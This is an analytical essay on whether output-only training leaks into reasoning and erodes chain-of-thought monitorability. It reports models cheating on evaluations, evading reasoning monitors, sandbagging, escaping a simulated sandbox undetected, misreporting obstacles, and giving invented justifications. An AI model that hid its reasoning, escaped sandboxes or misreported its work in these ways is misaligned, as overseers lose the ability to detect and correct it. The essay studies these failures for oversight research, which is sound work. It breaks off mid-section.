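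These recoveries suggest that a loss of monitorability need not be permanent, but they took dedicated training, so they don't show that monitorability returns when the original pressure stops. None of the three models had lost monitorability through a reward on outputs alone, so the method's effect on spillover is unknown. Anwar and colleagues also leave open whether the improvement survives further training, which matters if a developer goes on to grade the repaired model's outputs.

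## Why might reasoning stay largely free when only outputs are rewarded?

The dose comparison assumed that some fraction of the pressure on outputs reaches the reasoning. There are four arguments that this fraction is small in frontier models. A reward for correct answers doesn't depend on wording, models need the reasoning to solve hard tasks, they treat reasoning and output as different kinds of text, and monitorability held steady in two of OpenAI's large training runs. Results from newer models have considerably weakened the last two arguments.

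### Rewards that ignore wording

Suppose a model is rewarded only for whether its answer passes a test, and it copies a number from a file. Its reasoning might admit this or just state the number, but the answer and the reward are the same either way. Training pressure on a habit is proportional to the difference the habit makes to the reward, so here there is no pressure to admit the copying or to hide it, however long training lasts.

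This is true only on average, because a single update can favour one wording by luck. Suppose two candid and two quiet attempts share a prompt, and one of the candid attempts happens to fail. The average reward is 0.75, so the candid attempts get advantages of +0.25 and −0.75, while both quiet attempts get +0.25. The update makes candour less likely, even though candour did not cause the failure. In other groups, a quiet attempt will fail by chance, and the update will make candour more likely. OpenAI lists such drift from random noise among the ways that reinforcement learning could reduce monitorability, but this drift is no more likely to remove admissions than to add them.

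Training on checkable answers may even make reasoning more informative. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) examines how such training affects monitorability, and *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) notes that monitorability can improve even though the reward doesn't target it. The improvement depends strongly on the mix of training data, so developers can't assume every run will produce it.

One reply is that two wordings rarely have exactly the same chance of success. If the developer limits the length of the reasoning, an admission uses up tokens without helping to solve the task. Suppose, with invented numbers, that admitting the copying makes one more attempt in a thousand run out of tokens. The reward gap is then 0.001, and if half the attempts include the admission, the pressure is 0.001 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.00025. That is 300 times weaker than the pressure from the disclosure penalty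 in the earlier worked example, but it always pushes the model towards omitting the admission.

More seriously, the argument covers only rewards for checkable answers. Preference models and safety graders also score the message to the user. Training on checkable answers as well weakens the pressure from these graders but doesn't remove it.

### Hard tasks need the reasoning

A model that suppresses reasoning a task requires gets less reward, and in the earlier worked example this loss outweighed all but a large penalty. In July 2025, Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that models struggle to evade a monitor when a task is too hard to do without written reasoning. If a model can't hide such reasoning when it tries to, output training should not easily remove it as a side effect.

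The strongest recent support comes from OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra. When instructed to carry out hidden sabotage alongside an ordinary coding task, Astra was much more likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to evade monitors that saw only the reasoning. But OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide its reasoning inside unrelated text when a task required it to reason in writing.

*Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* estimates how much protection this provides. The researchers trained gpt-oss-20b on 15,000 of its own mathematics solutions, with the reasoning rewritten in the voices of different personas. They then gave it ordinary tasks with a hidden side task and checked whether a monitor could detect the side task in the reasoning.

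They scored monitorability with g-mean², a measure from OpenAI's work:

g-mean² = (share of real cases that the monitor flags) × (share of innocent cases that it does not flag)

A monitor that flags everything scores 0, as does one that flags nothing. The monitor averaged 0.94 on the original model. On the retrained model, it averaged 0.68 when the model wasn't told to hide the side task and 0.22 when it was. If the monitor raised false alarms on 5% of innocent cases, the rate the researchers aimed for, these scores mean it caught about 99%, 72% and 23% of the side tasks.

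The researchers also compared two sets of physics questions as side tasks. On questions that the retrained model could answer without written reasoning, and with no instruction to hide anything, it scored 0.16 lower than the original model. On questions that required reasoning, it scored 0.07 lower, so the loss was less than half as large when the task required reasoning, but it did not disappear. When the researchers used coding problems as the hidden task, concealment on one set occurred mostly in short chains of thought, and a set of competition problems remained easy to monitor throughout.

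The same approach worked on Kimi-K2.6, a large open model tested as an agent. In one case, the retrained model used a tool call to set up the secret deletion of emails but wrote only about the main task in its reasoning. The original model wrote openly about the deletion. Setting up a deletion takes one simple action and little planning. The monitor caught nearly all successful side tasks that took more steps, unless the model had been told to hide them.

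The best reply to the argument that reasoning stays free because the model needs it to solve the task is that much of what monitors look for isn't needed. A model may have to work out how to change a test file, but it doesn't have to write that the change is a cheat. Output training could therefore remove the comments on intent and leave the technical steps in place.

Models also need written reasoning for fewer tasks as they improve. OpenAI asked GPT-6 Astra which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told it to think about anything else. Its reasoning described sunlight on a wooden desk, a ceramic mug and floating dust, and it still gave the right answer. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) argues from published results that stronger base models can do more without written reasoning. The need to reason through tasks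 may therefore protect less of the written reasoning in each new generation.

### Reasoning and output as separate registers

People write private notes differently from formal letters, and linguists call such varieties of language registers. If a model similarly separates its reasoning from its output, a habit it learns for outputs should mostly not carry over to its reasoning.

OpenAI found some evidence of this when it asked models, including o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, follow-up questions about completed tasks, such as whether they had done "something sketchy". The models reasoned about each question before replying, and a monitor got more information when it could read this new reasoning than when it saw only the reply. OpenAI concluded that the models were not forthcoming in their answers to users but revealed more in their reasoning. Whatever made the answers reticent did not make the reasoning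 equally reticent, although the comparison doesn't show whether the reasoning had once been more open.

A larger study tested the separation with instructions. In March 2026, researchers at OpenAI and three universities released CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks that measures controllability. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, each task combines a question from an established benchmark with one instruction about the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters, avoiding certain keywords or adding a given word to every sentence. The score is the share of chains of thought that follow the instruction.

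The study covered 13 models, ranging from open models such as Qwen3-14B to GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*. OpenAI reports that the models followed instructions about their reasoning 0.1% to 15.4% of the time. The Decoder also gives 0.1% as the lowest score, for DeepSeek R1, but reports 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models followed similar instructions about their outputs 37.8% to 69.3% of the time, so even the disputed 36.1% for reasoning is below the lowest score for outputs.

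The models often understood their instructions. When GPT-5.2 was told to avoid the word "XOR", it noticed in its reasoning that it had already used the word, then used it four more times. Telling models that they were being monitored raised their scores by at most four percentage points. Automated searches for better prompts raised scores on some instructions, but the gains carried over poorly to new instructions.

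The result most relevant to spillover concerns OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning on mathematics, which rewarded only correct answers, cut its score for following instructions about the form of its reasoning by more than a factor of ten. However, scores also fall as reasoning gets longer, so if training lengthened the model's reasoning, that could account for part of the fall. The researchers studied this in a single small model trained on one subject.

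### How firm is the separation?

Some of the apparent separation may come from how reasoning begins. Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026), in *The First Few Tokens Matter*, found that two open models, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B, had a probability above 99% of starting their reasoning with "Okay". An instruction to write in capitals made suitable openings more likely, but not nearly enough to displace "Okay". Once the models had started in their usual way, they rarely switched to the requested form.

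The researchers then stopped both models from starting with "Okay" or "Alright", without retraining them or choosing another opening for them. Average compliance with eight kinds of instruction rose sharply, and rose further when the prompt also included examples of compliant reasoning.

| Condition | Qwen3-32B | OLMo-3.1-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 7.8% | 2.9% |
| Usual openings banned | 25.4% | 22.5% |
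| Usual openings banned, with examples | 49.0% | 37.4% |

If banning two words can raise compliance this much, reasoning and output are less separate than the CoT-Control scores suggest. But in a related test, the researchers started the reasoning with a few compliant words, which helped with many instructions to add something or change the style but made comparatively little difference to instructions to leave out a word. Omission matters most for spillover, so the result weakens the case for separation less than the averages imply.

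Frontier models have since become much more controllable. OpenAI ran CoT-Control on three of its models and compared chains of thought of similar length, between 750 and 1,250 tokens. GPT-5.5 Thinking complied 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%. The increase appeared in all three question sets and all eight types of instruction, not only in easy formatting instructions.

The Decoder reports 0.3% for the earlier GPT-5.4 Thinking, but that figure is for chains of thought of 10,000 characters, or roughly 2,500 tokens. Chains of that length are harder to control, so this comparison requires matching lengths.

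On a physics question, OpenAI asked models to reason in alternating capital and lowercase letters and not to mention the rule. GPT-5.5 spent much of its reasoning discussing whether and how to comply, then wrote normally. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to avoid the problem by writing mostly symbols. GPT-6 Astra wrote out its calculation in alternating letters from the start. All three answered correctly.

Astra's controllability also increased during reinforcement learning, the opposite of what happened in OLMo-3. OpenAI is still investigating the cause. It is fairly confident that no significant direct grading of the reasoning was involved, and quite confident that architectural changes don't explain the difference. The OLMo-3 result therefore can't support a general rule that reinforcement learning keeps the two registers separate.

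### Monitorability in large training runs

The most direct argument for a small effect comes from tracking frontier models during training. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, December 2025) introduces 13 evaluations with 24 task environments.

The evaluations use three kinds of test. Intervention tests change the task, for example by adding a hint, and measure whether the monitor can tell that the change influenced the answer. Process tests use problems with only a few possible solutions, such as a proof that needs a particular theorem, and the monitor has to identify which one the model used. In outcome-property tests, the monitor predicts a measurable feature of the output, such as whether the code cheats.

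All three kinds use g-mean², but intervention tests need an extra step, because a model might have given the hinted answer anyway. If *p*₀ is the share of attempts that give this answer without the hint and *p*₁ the share with it, the effect of the hint is

total effect = *p*₁ − *p*₀

If the hint raises the share from 20% to 80%, the total effect is 0.6. Dividing this by *p*₁ gives 0.75, so the hint accounts for about three quarters of the hinted answers. The score uses this ratio so that a monitor isn't penalized for finding no influence in answers the hint didn't affect.

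The researchers tracked these scores through two of OpenAI's frontier reinforcement learning runs. Monitorability rose in the early steps and changed little after that. OpenAI concluded that reinforcement learning at that scale did not materially degrade monitorability, though it noted that it had studied only two runs and that much larger ones might behave differently. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor.

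Scores on one test, which measured whether the reasoning revealed sandbagging (deliberately performing badly), did appear to fall late in a run. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, later traced the drop to noise. They sampled each problem 30 times with the intervention and 30 times without it, and kept every problem where the intervention seemed to have an effect. An intervention that does nothing will still seem to have a positive effect about half the time by chance. The monitor therefore lost marks for not detecting sandbagging that had not happened.

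The researchers' new method uses 60% of the samples to decide whether the effect is real and the rest to calculate the score. For a behaviour that occurs in 20% of attempts, a problem now needs an apparent effect of about 26 percentage points to qualify. Too few sandbagging problems qualified after about step 600 for them to report a score. The correction removes the evidence of a decline, but it doesn't show that monitorability stayed high in those later steps.

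A steady score is also compatible with some spillover. Guan and colleagues point out that a monitor can fill in information that the reasoning omits, such as the step 2 × 2 = 4 in a long multiplication. Similarly, if a model stopped writing that it had copied an answer, a monitor could still infer the copying from the lack of any calculation. If training made the reasoning longer, that could also offset a loss of candour. The scores therefore limit how much spillover could have harmed monitoring in these runs, but they are weaker evidence of how far the wording changed. No matching run without preference models or safety graders was available for comparison.

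The average also obscured a very weak result on Scruples, which tests whether a monitor can detect sycophancy, or excessive agreement with a user. The models' reasoning revealed little on this test. A preference model could plausibly reward such agreement, so spillover might explain the low score, but the score alone doesn't show that training caused it.

The study OpenAI published on 10 November 2026 is much less reassuring about later models. OpenAI found that both reinforcement learning and model-generated data can raise controllability, so a new model trained on text from older ones could become more controllable before its own reinforcement learning begins.

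OpenAI calls controllability and the ability to solve problems without written reasoning "imperfect proxies" for monitorability, but says that together they indicate reasoning will become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent. Its latest release fits that expectation. OpenAI's safety report, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests. The steady scores from 2025 come from an earlier generation of models, so they are weak evidence about current training.

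### Following an instruction and absorbing a habit

Controllability is a model's ability to follow instructions about its reasoning, which it does without any change to its weights. Spillover happens when output training stores a habit in the weights, and that habit then appears in the reasoning without any instruction. A model could be bad at following instructions about its reasoning and still be prone to spillover, so a rise in controllability does not by itself measure spillover.

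The small experiments suggest that penalties on outputs can change a model's reasoning even when the model is poor at following instructions about its reasoning. Their clearest results came from Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, whose reasoning changed readily when their outputs were penalized. Qwen3-32B follows instructions about its reasoning less than 8% of the time, and the CoT-Control study found that smaller open models tend to be less controllable, so the two smaller models were probably even worse at it. The low controllability scores of early 2026 were therefore weaker evidence against spillover than they seemed.

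High controllability doesn't show that spillover has occurred, either. GPT-6 Astra can write its reasoning in alternating capitals and then answer in ordinary English, which requires it to keep the two styles separate. Control can also make reasoning more informative. When the researchers asked the persona-trained version of gpt-oss-20b to state what had influenced its answers, its monitorability returned to about the original model's level on one set of questions and exceeded it on another.

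The two properties could still be connected through the conditioning route. Training can reinforce quiet reasoning only if the model sometimes produces it. A more controllable model may do so more often, particularly if it recognises that someone is checking its work. In one of OpenAI's tests, telling GPT-6 Astra that a monitor would read its reasoning sometimes made the reasoning disproportionately short. If reasoning length varied in a similar way during training, and the shorter reasoning led to outputs that graders preferred, the reward would make short reasoning more common.

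Evidence on whether controllability predicts concealment is mixed. Van Deventer and colleagues report that Haskins and colleagues found more controllable models were more likely to obfuscate their reasoning after training on documents about monitoring. The ability to add a set phrase to each sentence predicted obfuscation, but the ability to change the case of letters did not. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports that in some tests in OpenAI's November study, more controllable models were no better at evading monitors.

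Much may depend on the kind of control. Van Deventer and colleagues compared twelve models and found that those good at adding text or changing style were usually not good at leaving things out. Models with the first set of skills tended to be easier to monitor, while those good at omission were often harder to monitor. The study included only two omission tasks, so the pattern is tentative, but it suggests that a single controllability score can combine abilities with opposite implications for monitoring. The omission score is more relevant to concealment through spillover.

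## Has the reasoning of frontier models changed, and is spillover the cause?

Frontier models' reasoning has changed since 2024. In the newest OpenAI models it is shorter and discloses less about misbehaviour. Spillover is unlikely to explain the shorter text, but it could explain some of the missing disclosures, as could several other changes that happened at the same time.

### Readability

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, only for giving correct answers and for separating its reasoning from its answer in the required format. The training used no preference model or safety grader. The resulting reasoning was hard to read in places and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought.

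The training was long and did little to keep the reasoning from changing. Over 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each, the model made about 5.3 million attempts, more than 500 times as many as in a standard July run of the MATS experiments. The KL penalty had a coefficient of only 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps. The base model could use both languages, and the reward didn't favour either.

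For R1 itself, DeepSeek started with thousands of examples of conversational reasoning and added a reward for keeping to one language:

language reward = words in the target language ÷ all words in the reasoning

DeepSeek rewarded R1 for the share of words in its reasoning that were in the target language. If the target was English and 900 of 1,000 words were in English, the reward was 0.9. This made the reasoning more readable but slightly reduced performance. Because the reward put direct pressure on the reasoning, R1's tidier text is not evidence that reasoning stays readable by itself.

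Other models developed quirks without switching languages. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, used ordinary words such as "disclaim" and "overshadow" in ways that puzzled people who read its reasoning. In late 2025 the researcher Arun Jose compared 14 reasoning models and found that many of them wrote passages in their reasoning that neither people nor AI monitors could follow, but then gave readable answers.

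Preference models reward clear prose in the user's language, so spillover should make the reasoning more fluent and conventional. Strange text is a change in the opposite direction. It shows that reasoning can change a lot under a reward that doesn't score it, but it isn't evidence of spillover. If anything, it suggests that polished output had only a weak influence on the style of the reasoning in those models. Unreadable text doesn't rule out spillover of content, because a model could write in odd shorthand and also leave out an admission that graders dislike.

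By 2026 the main worry had shifted from strange text in models' reasoning to information missing from it. Anthropic tested whether Claude Mythos Preview relied on information hidden in its choice of words. It trained one copy of the base model on an earlier version's reasoning and another on paraphrases of that reasoning, which would have erased most hidden codes. The two copies did about equally well on mathematics, so the model was probably using information that was mostly in the ordinary meaning of the text.

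### The traces of six causes

A change in reasoning can have several causes, and each should leave a somewhat different trace.

| Cause | Trace it should leave |
|---|---|
| Spillover | Reasoning takes on the tone and omissions of graded outputs, mostly on topics that graders score |
| Direct pressure | Penalised content disappears from the reasoning, starting when a grader gains access to it |
| Pressure for short reasoning | Less text on every topic, with dropped steps and abbreviations; little difference between models at equal length |
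| Copying from earlier models' reasoning | The habit is present before the new model's own reinforcement learning, and its predecessor shares it |
| Architecture that does more computation per written token | The model solves harder problems with little or no text, including harmless ones |
| Awareness of being tested | Reasoning on similar tasks differs between tests and ordinary use |

Greater general capability should produce much the same signs as a new architecture, though the change should follow the existing trend more closely. The causes can also work together. For example, a model that needs less written reasoning can leave out an awkward admission with less harm to its performance.

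In the earlier worked example, candid reasoning raised task success from 0.5 to 0.9, so training favoured it unless the penalty per mention exceeded about 0.67. If a stronger model already succeeds 80% of the time without the candid text, candid reasoning raises success only from 0.8 to 0.9, and training favours it only while the penalty is below 0.1 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.17. A penalty of 0.5 would therefore suppress candid reasoning in the newer model but not in the older one. This means an unchanged grader can cause more spillover in each new generation of models.

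### Hints that models use but don't mention

In April 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic published the planted-hint experiment, which became the standard test of faithfulness. They counted how often a model's reasoning mentioned a hint that had changed its answer. Some hints were innocent, such as a user's own guess, and others were more suspicious, such as an answer from a source the model was not supposed to have.

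*IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian magazine Exame, reports that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, compared with 39% for DeepSeek R1. These rates are for finished models, which had been through many kinds of training, so they are not enough to establish a cause.

Chen and colleagues also found that rewarding a model for correct answers to mathematics and coding problems made it mention hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. They then rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to do this on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six environments they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. Instead, they often invented a justification for the wrong answer.

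No grader in those environments penalised mentioning the hint, so very low verbalisation rates can occur without any pressure against disclosure, perhaps because a model can pick the hinted option without written reasoning. A low rate in a frontier model is a sign of spillover only if the rate was higher before the outputs were graded, or is higher in a comparable model without the grading.

The test may also overstate unfaithfulness. According to Exame, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava found in work published in July 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps even if the reasoning never mentions it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures. A monitor might do better by looking for the hint's influence than for an explicit mention.

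*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a larger study, compared the reasoning of 12 open models with their answers in 10,506 cases where a misleading hint had influenced the model.

| Where the model acknowledged the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Both reasoning and answer | 32.3% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The reasoning thus acknowledged the hint in about 88% of cases, while the answers did so in about 33%. If the tendency to omit the hint had spread fully from the answers to the reasoning, the two rates would be similar. Even if the reasoning would otherwise have acknowledged every hint, spillover and all other causes together lowered its rate by only about 12 percentage points.

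This is some of the best evidence against strong spillover in deployed models. But the gap between reasoning and answers varied greatly with the model and the type of hint, so one model's reasoning may be much less candid than the average. The evidence also concerns hints in test questions, which developers may never have penalised models for mentioning. The rate was far higher than in Chen and colleagues' study, but the two studies used different models and hints, so the difference doesn't show that models became more candid.

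### How much reasoning moves without a disclosure penalty

To recognise spillover, researchers need to know how much monitorability changes when nothing in the reward concerns disclosure. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* provides this baseline for two small models, with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters. Zidi Xiong and colleagues at Harvard rewarded the models only for accuracy and format, and measured monitorability with g-mean², the 0-to-1 score described earlier. The later changes below are relative to the peak in the first 300 steps.

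| Training data | Gain in steps 0–300 | Further change in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| All types | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The choice of training data alone could therefore shift the score by about 0.1, sometimes downwards. Training the larger model on science questions made its reasoning significantly less monitorable on tests of coding and sandbagging. A similar fall in a frontier model's monitorability could be a side effect of its training data, so it would not by itself show spillover.

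Xiong and colleagues attribute the early gains mainly to more uniform responses and greater attention to the prompt. They found little sign that the answers depended more on the reasoning, so the gains may not mean that the models described their reasoning more accurately, either.

In *Reasoning Under Pressure* (2025), Matt MacDermott and colleagues tested how several training incentives affected a monitor's ability to work out a key hidden fact about a task from the model's reasoning. After allowing for differences in accuracy, they found no consistent effect from penalties on length or on departure from the starting model. Penalising the model when the monitor succeeded made the reasoning less informative, but rewarding it in those cases did not reliably make the reasoning more informative.

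That result makes length pressure a less certain explanation for lost information, though the Google DeepMind coin experiment shows that length pressure can do harm when it forces a model to use ambiguous abbreviations. The harmful incentive in MacDermott and colleagues' study put direct pressure on the reasoning, because the monitor read it. The study had no condition in which a grader penalised disclosure in outputs alone.

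### Cheating without reasoning about it

In July 2026 AISI published evidence from more realistic tasks. It gave five frontier models cybersecurity exercises in which they had to find a hidden string inside a simulated computer network, and ran each model 475 times. None of the prompts asked a model to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports cheating rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, with roughly 260 cases across the 2,375 runs. The true rates could be higher, because the automated monitor may have missed some cases.

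The models often did not reason about the cheating in their chains of thought. According to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it*, some wrote barely any reasoning for the step AISI flagged, since models determine how much they write before each action. Others considered whether an action would count as cheating and then took it anyway. When AISI asked the models afterwards, they both said what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time.

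Nearly empty reasoning before an action is more consistent with short reasoning than with spillover, which would more typically leave a fluent passage about the task that omits the awkward fact. The cases of open deliberation also count against a general habit of leaving things out. But the models gave guarded answers when questioned, and AISI's findings don't include a verbalisation rate for each model or a comparison with models trained without output graders. Some of the omissions could still be spillover from training on outputs.

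Direct pressure is another possible cause, because some of Anthropic's graders could accidentally see Mythos Preview's reasoning during training. But one test suggests that this accident can't fully explain the model's behaviour. Anthropic had models continue a transcript in which an agent had begun to undermine safety research in small ways. When Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its output didn't match its reasoning in 65% of cases, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6 and 8% for Sonnet 4.6. The accident had affected 8% of training episodes for all three models.

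### Shorter reasoning in GPT-6 Astra

The largest reported change came with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI found it less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes OpenAI's finding that Astra's shorter chains of thought often "omit or weaken the evidence the monitor needs". More of Astra's chains of thought were empty or nearly empty. Astra was also better at doing tasks without writing out the steps.

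OpenAI measured this with three monitors. One saw only the reasoning, one saw only actions and outputs, and one saw everything. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the results, concludes that Astra revealed less by default mainly because it wrote less, and that a monitor could still learn enough when the reasoning was long. This is the pattern that shorter reasoning would produce. If spillover were the main cause, Astra should disclose less than its predecessor even when both write the same amount.

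In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI interprets this as better alignment. But a monitor that relies partly on the reasoning may also raise fewer flags because the reasoning reveals less, so the decline in monitorability could explain some of the difference.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports how much models could do without written steps in tests before release. It expresses the difficulty of a mathematics problem as the time a strong competition student would need to solve it. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, puts GPT-6 Astra at about 40 minutes with no written working. No model AISI had tested before got past about 6 minutes.

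Astra's system card gave an earlier estimate of about 30 minutes, and AISI cautioned then that the model might have seen some of the problems during training. The rise is still too large to ignore, because *Astra is hard to monitor* estimates that general capabilities alone would have put Astra at 5 to 9 minutes.

Spillover can't have produced this ability, because penalizing tactless or incriminating answers doesn't teach a model to do more mathematics between one token and the next. The finding suggests greater capability, a change in architecture, or both. It also means that more of Astra's written reasoning is optional, so an output penalty can remove it more easily.

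Another of AISI's December results reflects how hard models' actions were to detect, and isn't evidence about their reasoning, because the monitor in the test read only actions. The test used a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what a model can reach. A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all its runs.

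AISI also found that recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. Like the controllability scores discussed earlier, this result measures what models can do, and AISI gave no figures for how often they leave things out in ordinary use.

### The dispute over architecture

Astra introduced a technique called recurrent depth. A conventional language model passes information through its layers once, from first to last, and then writes a token. With recurrent depth, information from a later layer returns to an earlier one, so some layers run at least twice before the model writes a token. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of a model with 100 layers used twice, which might reason nearly as well as one with 200 layers but need less memory.

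More passes through the layers affect monitoring because models use written text as working memory. The extra passes let a model do more steps per token, so it can solve easy problems without writing anything and harder ones with less text.

OpenAI said it was confident that architecture changes had not caused the fall in monitorability. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the depth of computation in its current frontier models was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Tomek Korbak, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, attributed the fall to a jump in intelligence rather than to direct pressure on the reasoning or to architecture.

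*Astra is hard to monitor* argues that capability doesn't explain everything. It accepts that Astra uses only a little recurrent depth, but says that the decline was well outside the previous trend and that nobody had predicted it. It also suggests a cause that OpenAI's explanation doesn't address. Recent training data may contain many descriptions of AI companies monitoring their models' reasoning, and a model could learn from them to write as if someone were always reading.

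According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI's later study of models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra linked the loss of transparency not only to capability but also to architecture, training methods and efforts to save computing power. A small model that reasons at length can sometimes match a stronger model that writes little. The small model is easier to monitor but costs more to run. A developer that wants cheap, fast answers therefore has a reason to prefer short reasoning even if no reward penalises length.

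Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak believed he was dismissed for repeatedly warning about monitorability, and Balesni said the three had been pressing for industry-wide commitments to preserve it. OpenAI said that they had mishandled sensitive information and that the dismissals were unrelated to raising safety concerns. In an open letter, the three argued that companies should not go ahead with developments that further reduce monitorability as long as they rely on it for safety.

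Much of the concern is about future models, in which looping could become more extensive and other designs might move still more reasoning out of the text. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) consulted experts for AISI in *Loss of Oversight*. The experts disagreed on whether architectures that reason mainly through internal numbers will replace those that reason in words.

Spillover has had little part in this argument. Korbak excluded direct pressure and architecture as explanations but did not mention graders that read only outputs. OpenAI uses such graders. In an essay for OpenAI, Pachocki writes that one of the two main methods of alignment training is to encourage good behaviour during reinforcement learning, usually with an AI evaluating the model's actions. OpenAI also changed its grading for Astra, so output rewards changed at the same time as monitorability fell. But Astra also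 had a stronger base model, a new architecture and new training data, and OpenAI has not released a version that differs only in its graders.

### Awareness of being tested

Models increasingly write that they may be in a test. Exame reports that OpenAI checked six models for this suspicion and found it in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, depending on the model, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of real coding sessions. According to thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, showed more signs of being aware of tests than GPT-6 Astra.

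This makes measured changes in reasoning harder to interpret. If a newer model recognises tests more often and is more guarded in them, its monitorability score can fall even if its reasoning in ordinary use stays the same. A model might also behave well in tests, which would give monitors few realistic cases of misbehaviour to detect.

The high rates provide a little evidence about spillover. A preference model would probably give a lower score to an answer that told the user "this looks like a test", so such remarks are presumably rare in outputs. They are common in reasoning, which suggests that output training has not removed from the reasoning everything that would seem out of place in an answer. OpenAI treats such remarks as useful evidence, and its system card for Astra tracks "verbalized metagaming", meaning reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model. A count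 of these remarks can include only the suspicions that a model writes down, so a lower count could mean that the model suspects less or that it leaves more of its suspicions unwritten.

### Signs that would fit spillover

The most distinctive sign of spillover would be reasoning that adopts habits graders reward in outputs. OpenAI's tests suggest that GPT-6 Astra adds fewer excessive or judgmental caveats to its answers than earlier models. If that habit had spread, its reasoning should also contain fewer such caveats, even on tasks where nothing else had changed, but the published result covers only the answers. The published evidence is also limited to outputs in the most promising case at Anthropic, where Mythos Preview learned to fill its outputs with disclaimers for an imagined reviewer.

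Reasoning that presents misconduct in a favourable light would be another sign, since outputs often do this. Mythos 5's reasoning, for example, described copying a finished solution as normal engineering. AISI has found that such text can mislead a monitor. In a security simulation, GPT-6.2 Astra, as the monitor, missed 19% of the transcripts in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation when shown only the actions, and 51% when also shown the full reasoning.

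Spillover could explain this if graders had rewarded Astra for persuasive accounts of its work and that habit had spread to its reasoning. But Chen and colleagues' models also invented justifications, even though their reward did not depend on how persuasive the text was. The monitor and the monitored model also came from the same family and may share blind spots. OpenAI's system card does not report how many transcripts the comparison included or why the monitor did worse.

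A third possible sign of spillover is that GPT-6.2 Astra's outputs and reasoning appear to have changed in the same direction. thezvi reports that it was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work, and better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests. A habit of omission that spread from its reports to its reasoning would explain both results, but so would two unrelated changes. A model's success at evading a monitor when asked to is also poor evidence of what it leaves out of its reasoning by habit.

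The uneven decline in Astra's monitorability is the observation that best fits spillover. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI's charts show that the decline came entirely from a few areas, especially destructive actions, hidden sabotage and health questions. In some other tests, monitorability remained nearly perfect or close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A new architecture or a general preference for brevity should affect harmless subjects as well, while spillover should be strongest where graders care most about what an output discloses.

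Health questions are especially interesting because most involve no misconduct that a model would need to hide. OpenAI still pays close attention to how its models answer sensitive ones. For Astra, it added training on responding to teenagers about subjects such as eating disorders and self-harm. If graders penalised certain remarks in those answers, they might also have become rarer in the reasoning.

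The commentator favours a different explanation, that the model writes less where its reasoning could be held against it. That would be closer to awareness of monitoring than to spillover. The affected tasks may instead need less written reasoning, since a model can answer many health questions from memory and carry out some destructive actions with a single command. The pattern is also only one commentator's reading of OpenAI's charts.

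## Which measurements would settle how large spillover is?

Since OpenAI changed so much at once in GPT-6 Astra, a useful experiment would change only the grading. Developers could do this in at least four ways, one of which needs no extra training. The numbers of tasks, runs and percentage points in these designs are suggestions.

### Repeating a late stage of training

A developer could take a checkpoint, a copy of the model's weights saved during training, from late in a reinforcement learning run and continue training three copies of it on the same tasks in the same order. The first copy would train with the output safety grader as usual, and the second would train without it. The third would use the reward targeting described earlier, so that the grader's reward applies only to the output tokens.

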